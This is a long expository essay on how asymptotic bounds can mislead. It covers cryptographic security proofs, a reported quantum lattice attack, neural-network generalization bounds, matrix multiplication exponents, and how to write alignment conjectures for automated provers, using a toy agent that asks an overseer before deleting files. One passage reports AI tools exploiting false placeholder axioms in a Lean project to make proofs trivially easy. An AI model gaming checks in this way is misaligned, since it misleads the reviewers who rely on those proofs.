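The asymptotic definition of security uses a parameter n, such as the key length. A scheme is secure if, for every attacker whose running time grows polynomially with n, the chance of success eventually falls below 1/n^c for every power c. A scheme may satisfy this definition even if anyone can break it in a second at every key length up to a million bits.

In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and colleagues developed concrete security as an alternative to asymptotic security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with a probability above ε. The proof is usually a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a method for solving a hard problem such as factoring. In a concrete proof, the cryptographer also tracks how much time the conversion adds and how much it lowers the probability of success.

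In 1996 Bellare and Rogaway used this approach to compare two ways of signing messages with RSA. In the simpler one, the signer hashes the message to a large number and applies the secret RSA operation to it. They proved that an attacker who computes q hashes and then forges a signature with probability ε gives a method for inverting RSA with probability of about ε/q. Anyone can compute hashes, so q could be 2⁶⁰. Even a forger who always succeeds then gives a method that works once in 2⁶⁰ runs, and each run takes at least 2⁶⁰ steps, which makes 2¹²⁰ steps in total. Factoring a 1,024-bit key is faster, at about 2⁸⁰ steps, so the proof doesn't rule out such a forger. It does rule one out for a 3,072-bit key, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to factor.

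Calculating the loss led Bellare and Rogaway to design a better scheme called PSS, which mixes random bits into the hash and has a proof that loses almost nothing. Both schemes are secure under the asymptotic definition, so the difference between them doesn't show up there.

Users can also work out from a concrete bound when to change keys. For several common ways of encrypting with a block cipher, the bound on the attacker's advantage contains a term of about q²/2^b, where q is the number of blocks encrypted and b is their length in bits. For AES, which has 128-bit blocks, this term is 2⁻⁶⁴ after 2³² blocks. For the older cipher triple DES, which has 64-bit blocks, the term reaches 1 after the same number of blocks (34 gigabytes), so the bound is vacuous. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed that the danger was real by recovering a secret login cookie from 785 gigabytes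 of traffic encrypted with triple DES.

### The Blum–Blum–Shub generator

A vacuous bound doesn't always mean danger. Koblitz and Menezes began a long series of critiques of security proofs with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). In a 2006 sequel, they put real sizes into the proof for the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which produces bits meant to look random.

The generator multiplies two secret primes to get an n-bit number N. It then repeatedly squares a secret starting number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, and outputs the last j bits of each remainder. With N = 77 and a starting number of 4, the remainders are 16, 25, 9 and 4, and their last bits are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

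Asymptotically, the generator is secure if factoring is hard, because any efficient way to distinguish its output from random bits would give an efficient way to factor N. Internet engineers recommended taking up to log₂ n bits per squaring, where n is the length of N in bits, so up to nine bits for n = 768. They described predicting the output as provably as hard as factoring.

One concrete version of the theorem guarantees security against attackers who run for at most

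L(n) · (ε/M)⁸ / (2^(4j+27) · n³)

steps. Here L(n) is the time it takes to factor an n-bit number, M is the number of output bits, and ε is the attacker's advantage over guessing. Koblitz and Menezes took n = 768, j = 9, M = 10⁷ and ε = 0.01. A common estimate puts L(768) at about 3 × 10²⁰. The factor (ε/M)⁸ is 10⁻⁷², and the denominator is about 4 × 10²⁷. The theorem therefore guarantees security against attackers who run for less than 10⁻⁷⁹ steps.

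The same theorem requires N to have about 42,000 bits for protection against attacks of 2⁸⁰ steps, even if the generator outputs only one bit per squaring. Squaring a number of this length by the ordinary method takes about 3,000 times as long as squaring a 768-bit number, and each squaring produces one bit instead of nine, so the generator would be about 27,000 times slower.

Later proofs lose less, but still too much for these sizes. *A Survey of Results on the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Number Generator* quotes an improved bound that gives the permitted running time as one term minus another. With Koblitz and Menezes's sizes, the first term is only about 4 × 10⁻⁹ steps, even before the subtraction. The survey also gives sizes that are supposed to be safe against 2¹⁰⁰ steps: a 6,800-bit N, five bits per squaring and about a million outputs. But for these sizes, the first term of the bound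 as printed is about 2¹¹¹ and the second about 2¹³⁵, so the permitted time is negative. Either the printed bound or the example must contain an error, which is easy to miss without doing the calculation.

Defenders of such proofs reply that a loose reduction still rules out structural flaws. Suppose the generator added a fixed secret number at each step instead of squaring. An observer could soon work out the rest of the sequence, however long N was, so not even a loose reduction from factoring could exist for this generator. For the real generator, a prediction method that stayed efficient as n grew would also give an efficient way to factor, so this type of flaw can't exist unless factoring is easy.

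This is a fair defence of the design, but it doesn't justify a particular key length. The theorem doesn't rule out an attack that takes 2⁴⁰ steps at 768 bits. Anyone who chooses 768 bits is relying on nobody having found a better attack than factoring, and researchers factored a 768-bit number in 2009.

Calculating a bound would not reveal some faults. Koblitz and Menezes, in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, also discuss inadequate definitions, such as ones that ignore side channels like a device's power consumption, which an attacker can measure for clues without attacking the mathematics.

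### An attack that works only in the limit

Asymptotic statements about attacks need the same scrutiny. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, for some lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice-based encryption relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in it. NIST, the US standards agency, chose this approach for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

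The standards use structured lattices, which consist of k components of size n and allow shorter keys. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm as n^(poly(k)·log n), ignoring polynomial factors. For any fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial in n but more slowly than any exponential.

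Suppose that for some k the exponent is c·log₂ n. The standards have n = 256, so the running time is 2^(64c). The attack would take 2⁶⁴ steps if c were 1, which is few enough to worry about, and 2¹⁰²⁴ if c were 16, but the asymptotic theorem is the same in both cases.

The dependence on k matters too. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers, though the constants made the attack impractical. According to an update quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, the running time is also exponential in a power of k, so Aaronson thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve that dependence.

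CIRG, a panel of cryptographers that received the results two weeks before publication, first checked which quantity has to grow for the speed-up to appear. That quantity is n, but the standards keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. The panel then used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many quantum operations it would need. Even for the smallest versions of the two standards, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, the estimate is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already infeasible.

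Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the sizes in use are much too small for the asymptotic gain to appear, but thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the keys. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement contains no technical details, so outsiders can't retrace NIST's reasoning. The statement also covers only the published results, and AI companies have privately told the US government about other discoveries that affect cryptography in use.

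The panel expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't say whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. A hidden constant in the exponent makes this hard to predict. The smallest version of ML-KEM is supposed to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes roughly 2¹⁴³ classical operations. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would have to become 2⁸⁵⁷ times faster to match that. Dividing the exponent by seven would be enough, and improvements of that kind are less far-fetched than the size of the speedup suggests. The true exponent is well above 1,000, so it would have to be divided by more than seven, but the panel doesn't say how much more. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support. In ML-KEM this means a larger k, which also increases the number of operations the new attack needs.

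An attack can also matter a great deal at real sizes even if it is unimpressive asymptotically. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack still takes exponential time, so the theoretical classification of the problem didn't change. But The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, this cuts the time from 585 years to under five minutes. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², both still out of reach.

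### Generalization bounds for neural networks

A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained model does on new examples than on its training examples. The simplest kind counts the models that training could have produced. If there are H of them and m independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap in error rates is at most

√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

A small network with 471,601 parameters of 32 bits each, trained on 55,000 images, has about 15 million bits in total. ln H is then about 10.5 million, and the gap is at most 975 percentage points. To lower the bound to roughly 11 points, the network would have to fit into about 2,000 bits, which is about 7,500 times fewer.

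A useful bound has to depend on which function the network learned. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on images with labels chosen at random from ten classes, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. On new images labeled the same way, any network is wrong 90% of the time. A bound that covers every function such a network can learn therefore has to allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test error, however cleverly it measures that class of functions.

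Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found such a bound in 2017 for the small network above. Its task was to distinguish handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from those from 5 to 9. Their method goes like this:

1. Before looking at the data, choose a prior, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the parameters.
2. Train the network in the usual way.
3. Replace the trained network with a cloud of similar networks, by adding random noise to every parameter. Adjust the cloud to make it as wide as possible while its error stays low.
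4. Apply a PAC-Bayes theorem. It bounds the average error of networks from the cloud, and uses the distance between the cloud and the prior in place of ln H.

A wide cloud takes fewer bits to describe, because the exact value of each parameter doesn't matter. Here the distance corresponded to about 7,400 bits instead of 15 million. The resulting error bound was 16.1%, while the actual error on new images was about 3.4%. With random labels, the bound became vacuous again, as it should.

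Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound applies to random networks near the trained network, not to the trained network itself. Testing the trained network on new images gives a better bound on its error. It was wrong on less than 2% of 10,000 new images, so by Hoeffding's inequality its true error is below 4% with 99.9% confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful for explaining why a network with so many parameters didn't just memorize its data. Both bounds assume that future images come from the same source as the old ones.

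In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended this approach to language models. They restricted the training of a GPT-2-sized model (124 million parameters) so that the trained model could be described briefly. Their bound on the error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) was non-vacuous but still above 90%, compared with an error rate of 99.998% for random guessing among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

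Counting individual tokens as data instead of whole documents gave much better results. A rough calculation for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, shows why. At 16 bits per parameter, the model has 0.56 bits per training token, and the simple formula limits the gap to 44 points. Compressing the model to two bits per parameter lowers the limit to 16 points. The model is 150,000 times as large as Dziugaite and Roy's network, but it was trained on 36 million times as much data.

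The bound again applies to a substitute, in this case the compressed model, which may make more mistakes than the original. Treating tokens as data also limits the bound. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so the theorem concerns how well the model would predict a fresh next token after each context that occurs in the training text. It doesn't cover contexts from new documents, which are what a user would care about.

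In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues studied how the bound changes as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a fixed amount of computation use about 20 training tokens per parameter, whatever the model's size. At four bits per parameter, the simple formula then gives a gap of 26 points for every size. Finzi and colleagues used a sharper inequality that accounts for the variance of the loss. Both the variance and the damage from compression fall as models grow, so their bound gets tighter with scale.

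*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) derives a bound without compression, for a learner that averages over all the models in the class, much like Solomonoff's predictor. If models close to the true source have a combined prior weight of w, the learner's average excess loss over m tokens is at most ε² + log₂(1/w)/m bits per token, where ε² measures how close they are. With w = 2^(−1,000,000) and a billion tokens, the second term is only 0.001, however many other models the class contains. But nobody knows w for a real network and real text. The theorem also assumes that the class contains the true source, and it bounds the loss of the average over all models, not of the single network a developer would deploy.

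### What an exponent leaves out

For algorithms, the most common asymptotic statement is an exponent. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can apply it repeatedly. For n = 1,024, ten rounds take 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 1.07 billion. The general exponent is log₂ 7, or about 2.807. Strassen's method needs extra additions, but it can still be faster than the usual method for matrices with a few thousand rows.

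In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. This means that no algorithm has a lower exponent, and that for every γ > 0 some algorithm takes at most C·n^(9/4+γ) operations, where C may depend on γ.

Suppose Strassen's method takes n^2.807 operations to multiply two n×n matrices and the new method takes C·n^2.25. If C is 1,000, the new method takes fewer operations once the matrices have more than about 240,000 rows, which is a realistic size. If C is a million, the matrices need more than about 58 billion rows, and storing one of them at eight bytes per entry would take 27 billion terabytes.

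The real constants are far worse. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), OpenAI's original proof of the upper bound gives "no competitive finite matrix size" because it doesn't construct an algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) does construct one, but calls it "galactic", meaning that its advantage appears only at impractically large sizes.

Pass's construction shows where the size comes from. Its main tool gets c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications, but makes the polynomials slightly longer. Larger values of c lead to better exponents, with limits of about 2.69 for c = 3, 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100. But for c = 100, the tool yields only 2% more products than multiplications. Pass increases this gain by using polynomials in several variables, each of which multiplies the ratio of products to multiplications by 1.02. A later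 step roughly doubles the number of multiplications, so there is no net saving with fewer than 36 variables. With 36 variables, the method performs 100³⁶, or 10⁷², multiplications as a single package, and it applies only to matrices with even more columns than that. This construction will therefore never be run, though another might work for smaller matrices.

The lower bound is more useful at ordinary sizes because it is explicit. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with 170 billion for Strassen's method, so no algorithm can reduce Strassen's count at this size by a factor of more than about 340. The new bound improves on an older one of about 2.5n² only for matrices with more than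 625 rows.

Maier adds that the Lean version proves the value of the exponent but doesn't include the explicit bound. Lean therefore hasn't checked the part of the result that applies to a matrix with 10,000 rows.

Exponents can also mislead in a comparison between two new methods. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) compares several constructions for one part of an algorithm that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The construction with the best exponent, 3.914, reaches it only in the limit as the blocks grow. It needs a block parameter in the tens of thousands to outperform one of the others, and a different construction is best at a fixed block size.

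### When a good limit comes with good finite behaviour

Asymptotic progress has sometimes led quickly to practical methods. The standard example is linear programming, which finds the best plan under linear constraints. The simplex method of 1947 works well in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another method always takes polynomial time. His method was too slow to replace simplex, but it showed that polynomial time was possible, and five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time method that was also fast in practice. In matrix multiplication, researchers lowered the exponent for more than fifty years after Strassen, but programmers still use Strassen's method or the ordinary one.

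A proof is more likely to give usable numbers when the first step of the method already helps. Strassen's algorithm saves one multiplication in eight at the first step, and repeating the step adds to the saving. Hedge, the method for following the best of many predictors, makes one small correction per round, and its regret bound has a constant of at most 2. By contrast, Pass's algorithm gains nothing until the package is enormous, and Hutter's fastest algorithm has to search through all shorter proofs before its factor-of-five bound becomes useful.

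A bad number can also come from the proof instead of the method. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator and most neural networks do much better than their bounds, whereas the lattice attack is as slow as the panel estimated. The remedy depends on which is the cause. Much of the size of Kosoy's delegation bound, for example, comes from the crude last step of its proof. A simulation with ten hypotheses could show whether the agent needs anything like 10¹⁶ rounds. If it learns in a few thousand, a prover should look for a better proof about the same agent. A better proof wouldn't help AIXItl, because its long running time comes from the algorithm itself, which runs every program up to a given length at every step.

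## Writing the conjecture for a prover and judging the proof

Anyone who wants a prover to find a useful bound has to write a statement that a useless bound can't satisfy. An example small enough to prove by hand shows how.

Suppose an AI agent clears out an archive of T files. For each file in turn, it deletes the file, keeps it, or asks a human overseer, who knows whether anyone will need it. Deletions are irreversible. The agent starts with N rules for telling needed files from useless ones. One of the rules is right about every file, but the agent doesn't know which. We hope to prove that an agent that may ask for help avoids irreversible harm, where harm is the number of needed files it deletes.

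### Four rungs

This hope can become a conjecture of four different strengths, which form a ladder:

1. The average harm per file tends to zero as T grows.
2. For some constant C and some power a < 1, the harm is at most C·T^a for every T.
3. C is a stated formula in the number of rules, the accepted chance of failure δ and the number of questions.
4. At stated sizes, the harm is below a stated number. For example, with about a million rules, a million files and 100,000 questions, the agent deletes fewer than 2,000 needed files with probability 99.9%.

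In a language like Lean, rung 1 could look like this:

```
theorem rung_one :
    ∃ A : Agent, ∀ N : ℕ, ∀ w : World N,
      Tendsto (fun T => expectedHarm A w T / T) atTop (𝓝 0)
```

`World N` stands for N rules, a sequence of files and the assumption that one of the rules is right. The last line is Lean's notation for "the expected harm divided by T tends to 0 as T grows". Any agent with this property satisfies the statement.

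Rung 3 has to name the agent and spell out the bound:

```
theorem rung_three (N T : ℕ) (p δ : ℝ) (w : World N)
    (hN : 2 ≤ N) (hp : 0 < p ∧ p ≤ 1) (hδ : 0 < δ ∧ δ < 1) :
    expectedQuestions (asker p) w T ≤ p * T ∧
    prob (errors (asker p) w T >
      Nat.log 2 N * Real.log (Nat.log 2 N / δ) / p) ≤ δ
```

`Nat.log 2 N` is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded down, and `Real.log` is the natural logarithm. Keeping a useless file counts as an error, because otherwise an agent that never deletes anything would have a perfect score.

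The agent called `asker` decides at random whether to ask about each file, with probability p. If it asks, it follows the answer and drops every rule that disagrees with it. If it doesn't ask, it follows the majority of the remaining rules. Write L for log₂ N, rounded down. The proof has three steps:

1. Call a file a trap file if the majority of the remaining rules is wrong about it. Asking about a trap file eliminates at least half of those rules. The right rule always stays, so this can happen at most L times, after which only the right rule is left.
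2. The agent asks about each trap file with probability p. The chance that it gets more than g of them wrong before it asks about one is at most (1 − p)^g, which is at most e^(−pg).
3. For g = ln(L/δ)/p, this chance is at most δ/L. There are at most L such stretches, so with probability at least 1 − δ the agent makes at most L·ln(L/δ)/p errors in total.

For 2²⁰ rules, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 1,981 errors, which is the example for rung 4. A sharper calculation for the same agent lowers the bound to about 340.

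We can also prove rungs 1 and 2 using a variant of the agent that asks about file t with probability 1/√t. For every T, its expected number of errors is at most √T · log₂ N, and it asks at most 2√T questions on average.

### Empty proofs and the checks that expose them

If the variant is changed to delete the first 10¹⁰⁰ files without asking, it still satisfies rung 1, because a finite number of early errors divided by T tends to zero. It also satisfies rung 2, with C = 10⁵⁰ + log₂ N. This is the same weakness as in the finite-change theorem for logical inductors. The formula in rung 3 rules out such a delay. A theorem that still holds for the delayed agent can't support a claim about any real archive.

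The order of the quantifiers can also make a statement trivial. If C may depend on T, rung 2 holds for every agent, because no agent can lose more than T files, so C = T is always large enough. If rung 1 began with "for every world there is an agent", a prover could pick, for each world, an agent with the right rule built in.

An explicit formula must still give a useful bound at realistic sizes. If the rules are all programs of up to 1,000 bits, L is 1,000. With p and δ both equal to 0.001, the bound is 13.8 million errors, but the archive has only a million files.

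The next test is whether a trivial agent satisfies the conjecture. An agent that asks about every file never makes an error, so a conjecture that doesn't limit the number of questions is true but worthless. Rung 3 does limit them, but a low error bound still requires many. The asker's expected number of errors is at most L·(1 − p)/p. For a million rules, this bound falls below one only if p exceeds 20/21, so the overseer would decide more than 95% of the files.

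It also helps to compare the asker with a simple, cautious agent that asks whenever the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the cautious agent never makes an error and asks at most N − 1 questions. With 1,000 rules and a million files, that is at most 999 questions, while the asker has a bound of 82,000 errors with about as many questions. A proof of rung 3 at these sizes would be correct, but it would be about the agent with the weaker guarantee. With a million rules, the cautious agent may have to ask about nearly every file, so the asker is worth studying again.

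Assumptions can contradict each other in ways that are easy to miss. In a version where the overseer acts instead of answering, an author might assume both that the overseer always takes the best action and that it takes every safe action with positive probability, so that the agent can learn what is safe. If some action is safe but not the best, no overseer satisfies both assumptions, and every conclusion follows from them, including zero harm. To catch this, the prover should construct a case that meets all the assumptions before it starts on the theorem. The agent should be able to go wrong in that case, since a world in which all rules agree tests very little.

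Projects often enter published results in Lean with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Tao reports that in the number theory project, AI tools often exploited such entries that were false as written and so could be used to prove anything. Reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when later, difficult results also became mysteriously easy.

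Finally, the prover should try to prove the statement's negation. Suppose someone writing rung 3 forgets the condition 0 < p. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so for p = 0 the theorem would imply that an agent that never asks makes no errors. A prover should find a counterexample quickly, and the writer can then add the missing condition. Tao's team ran such searches over its whole collection with reasonable success, but the searches were far from comprehensive. Failing to refute a statement is therefore only weak evidence that it is right.

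### How often formal statements go wrong

Formal Conjectures, the public collection of problems in Lean, gives some idea of how often formalizations contain errors. It had 2,615 statements when Firsching and colleagues described it, of which 1,029 were open research problems. Its contributors had fixed 291 formalization errors, or about one for every nine statements. In 48% of these, the Lean version misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. In another 35%, the author had missed a subtlety in how Lean represents things.

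Some of the errors concern the difference between asymptotic and finite statements. One of Erdős's problems asks about an inequality for sums of N cosines. It is meant only for sufficiently large N, a condition so common in number theory that authors often leave it out, but the first Lean version stated the inequality for every positive N. Another entry defined polynomial growth of a group by a bound of C·n^d for every n, including zero. At n = 0 the bound is zero for every d > 0, but the quantity it limits is 1, so the definition excluded groups it was meant to include. Anyone who writes a bound of the form C·T^a can make the same mistake.

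Several of the collection's safeguards against errors would also suit alignment conjectures. New definitions come with small test theorems. These tests and basic facts about the definitions make up almost a quarter of all entries. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements. Even a successful proof can reveal an error in the statement, so it is worth checking which assumptions the proof needs. One Erdős problem contained an unintended extra assumption, but the prover Aristotle solved it without using that assumption.

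Formal Conjectures also lets an author ask a prover for a value as well as a proof, by writing `answer(sorry)` where the value belongs. This suits rung 3, since the author may not know the right formula in advance. But Lean can't check whether an answer is informative. A prover asked for the smallest C that works could answer with "the smallest C that works" in Lean notation and prove that it is correct. The author should therefore require a formula built from named quantities and ordinary arithmetic.

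Older collections contain errors too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) cites corrections to 118 of the 371 problems (31.8%) in the benchmark ProofNet and to 8.6% of PutnamBench. Comparing formal statements automatically doesn't solve the problem. One strict method for deciding whether two statements are equivalent is always right when it reports a match, but finds only 30.9% of the true matches. A more permissive one finds 48.3% and is right 98% of the time.

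Min and colleagues also point out that a statement depends on a whole formal theory. Much of that theory was already in Mathlib for the prime number theorem, but for the archive example someone has to define an agent, an overseer, a world and expected harm. Each definition can contain an unnoticed error. The theorem takes only a few lines, but readers have to check all of these definitions to know what it means.

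### Learning theory in Lean

Lean proofs about learning algorithms exist on several rungs. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved that Q-learning converges. Q-learning estimates how much future reward each action leads to in each state and corrects these estimates after every step. The theorem covers finitely many states and actions and a fixed way of acting that keeps visiting all of them. If the correction at step t has size 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1, the estimates converge to the right values with probability one. The Lean conclusion is a single `Tendsto` with no rate, as in rung 1.

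The proof does come close to giving a rate, however. One of its lemmas shows that, from some step on, each correction shrinks a measure of the error by a certain factor, apart from noise and a small extra term. Zhang expects convergence rates to follow from this inequality, in some cases immediately and in others once a finite version of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem is available. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Zhang wrote with Xinyu Liu and Zixuan Xie, gives a pen-and-paper treatment of such rates.

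Getting from there to rung 3 would take more work, because the lemma guarantees only that its constants exist. Those constants could also be bad, because the proof raises each error to a power m, which must be large enough that γ′·K^(1/m) is below 1. Here K is the number of state-action pairs, and γ′ < 1 is a constant of the problem. With K = 500 and γ′ = 0.99, m must be above 618. A formula taken from this proof would depend on exponents like this, though another proof might avoid them.

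Even the asymptotic theorem took Zhang three months of part-time work, with help from language models, and about 10,000 lines. About 1,000 of those lines establish one fact about conditional expectations that takes a single line on paper. Provers have improved a lot since, so the same job should now take much less work.

*Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) reaches rung 3. Its Lean theorem bounds a learner's error rate by

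L* + 12√(L*·Γ) + 20Γ,

plus two small correction terms. L* is the error rate of the best rule in the class, and Γ depends on the complexity of the class and the amount of data. With explicit constants, a reader can work out what the theorem requires. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time and the learner may be wrong 2% of the time, Γ has to be below about 0.000055. The Lean code also contains a lower bound that holds for every possible learner, so a user can see how much a better algorithm could still gain.

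A regret bound in *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows why a reader should also check the axioms. The supplement reports 57 proved theorems and no use of `sorry`, but it also lists 12 axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. They express standard facts about matrices that Mathlib lacked, so they are probably harmless. But one wrongly copied axiom could make every later theorem worthless, like the false entries in Tao's project. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this check takes seconds. The bound is of order d√(T log T) with an unspecified constant, which puts it on rung 2.

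### The no-coincidence conjecture

The archive example is artificial, but researchers have published alignment conjectures that are almost ready for a prover. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, and part of its programme depends on such explanations existing. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that assumption into a conjecture about circuits.

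A reversible circuit maps each string of 3n bits to a different string of 3n bits. Say that a circuit is hit-free if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). For n = 10 we would expect about 1,000 hits among a million inputs, and the chance of none at all is about 10^(−445). If a circuit is hit-free anyway, its structure should contain a reason. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time program, the verifier, meets two conditions:

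- For every hit-free circuit, there is a hint of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept.

The conjecture doesn't specify the polynomials for the running time and the hint length, so it is on rung 2 at best. ARC suspects that a hint only slightly longer than the circuit's description is enough, which would be a stronger claim. The two bounds may also depend on the 99% figure. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its author suspects that 1 − ε could replace 99% if the hint length or the running time may grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, e^(1/ε) is about 3 × 10⁴³. The author chose 99% partly to avoid these questions. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger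 versions of itself, so the exact percentage may not matter much.

Earlier versions of the conjecture were trivial in ways the checks above are meant to catch. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could ignore the hint and run the circuit on random inputs. If the circuit outputs 0 on even 1% of inputs, 1,000 tests reveal this with probability 99.996%. Another version, about counting triangles in networks, turned out to be true, but for an uninteresting reason.

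A finite version of the conjecture has to limit the length of the verifier's program, because for any fixed n the program could contain a table of all the answers. It also needs an n large enough that the verifier can't run the circuit on every relevant input. For n = 10 there are only about a million such inputs, but for n = 50 there are 2¹⁰⁰, and a limit of, say, 10¹⁵ steps would prevent the verifier from trying them all.

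Nobody seems to have published an attempt by a prover to settle the conjecture, and in its present form it would be a strange target. ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out that some circuit is hit-free purely by chance. Refuting the conjecture without extra assumptions looks no easier. If NP = coNP, every hit-free circuit has a short proof that it is hit-free, and a verifier that checks such proofs meets both conditions, as long as hit-free circuits are rare. A refutation would then also prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. A better task for a prover would be to refute the conjecture under a standard cryptographic assumption, or to find a hit-free circuit that defeats a specific verifier.

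ARC has since moved on to the Matching Sampling Principle. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as the claim that, for any type of network and any desired accuracy, some "mechanistic" method estimates a network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average over random networks. A mechanistic method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour it has seen, but ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Without one, the principle is trivially true, because sampling itself could count as the method.

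Specific cases are ready for a prover. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple random networks more efficiently than sampling. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, sampling needs about 10,000 runs for a typical error of 0.01. A rung 4 conjecture could be that, for a specific architecture, the algorithm achieves the same accuracy with only as much compute as 1,000 runs. ARC has also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks, and the contest tests such claims by experiment.

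### What each rung costs

In the archive example, moving up the ladder has the following costs.

| Rung | Rules it can cover | What the author has to fix | What the proof has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any infinite list | Agent, overseer and harm as general concepts | A limit, possibly by contradiction |
| 2 | A finite list, if one C must serve all worlds | Also the power of T | A rate |
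| 3 | A finite list of N rules | Also a particular agent, p, δ and the formula | Every constant along the way |
| 4 | One list size | Also all the numbers | Arithmetic, once rung 3 is proved |

Rung 1 covers cases that the later rungs don't. Suppose the list contains every rule that marks finitely many files as needed. Then for any T, every pattern of needed and useless files among the first T files fits some rule on the list. If the pattern is random, an agent is wrong on average about half of the files it doesn't ask about, so no single C works for every world if the agent rarely asks. Rung 1 still holds for this list. If the agent gives each rule a prior weight and follows the weighted majority, the remaining weight can be halved at most log₂(1/w) times, where w is the weight of the right rule. This bound depends on w, so the constant differs from world to world.

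Proof search is now the cheapest part of the work for many problems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at less than $2,000 each. At $2,000 per attempt, trying all four rungs and their negations would cost $16,000. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution, so the cost per success may be higher. Searching longer doesn't always help much. When Firsching and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 100 solved problems, it proved 45% with 1,000 simulations per problem and 50% with 16,000. A newer system proved 66%, at up to $100 per problem.

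Most of the cases from 2026 in which AI tools had to produce explicit constants come from number theory. For the result about highly abundant numbers, a progress report in the Lean community's chat archive gives 89,693², or about 8 billion, as the explicit threshold for "sufficiently large n". If the exponent loses its superscript, the threshold becomes 896,932, which is about 9,000 times too small. In alignment theory, the closest case is Li and Teng's work on approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, where AI tools helped to derive explicit bounds. No one seems to have published a comparable attempt on a conjecture about overseers or irreversible harm.

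### Starting low or starting high

The case for starting on rung 1 is that constants tie a theorem to details that will change. If the archive agent switches from a plain majority to a weighted one, the formula in rung 3 changes from log₂ N to log₂(1/w), while rung 1 stays the same. Early theories of alignment change much more than this. A first result without good numbers can also be improved quickly. OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture came out in May 2026, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

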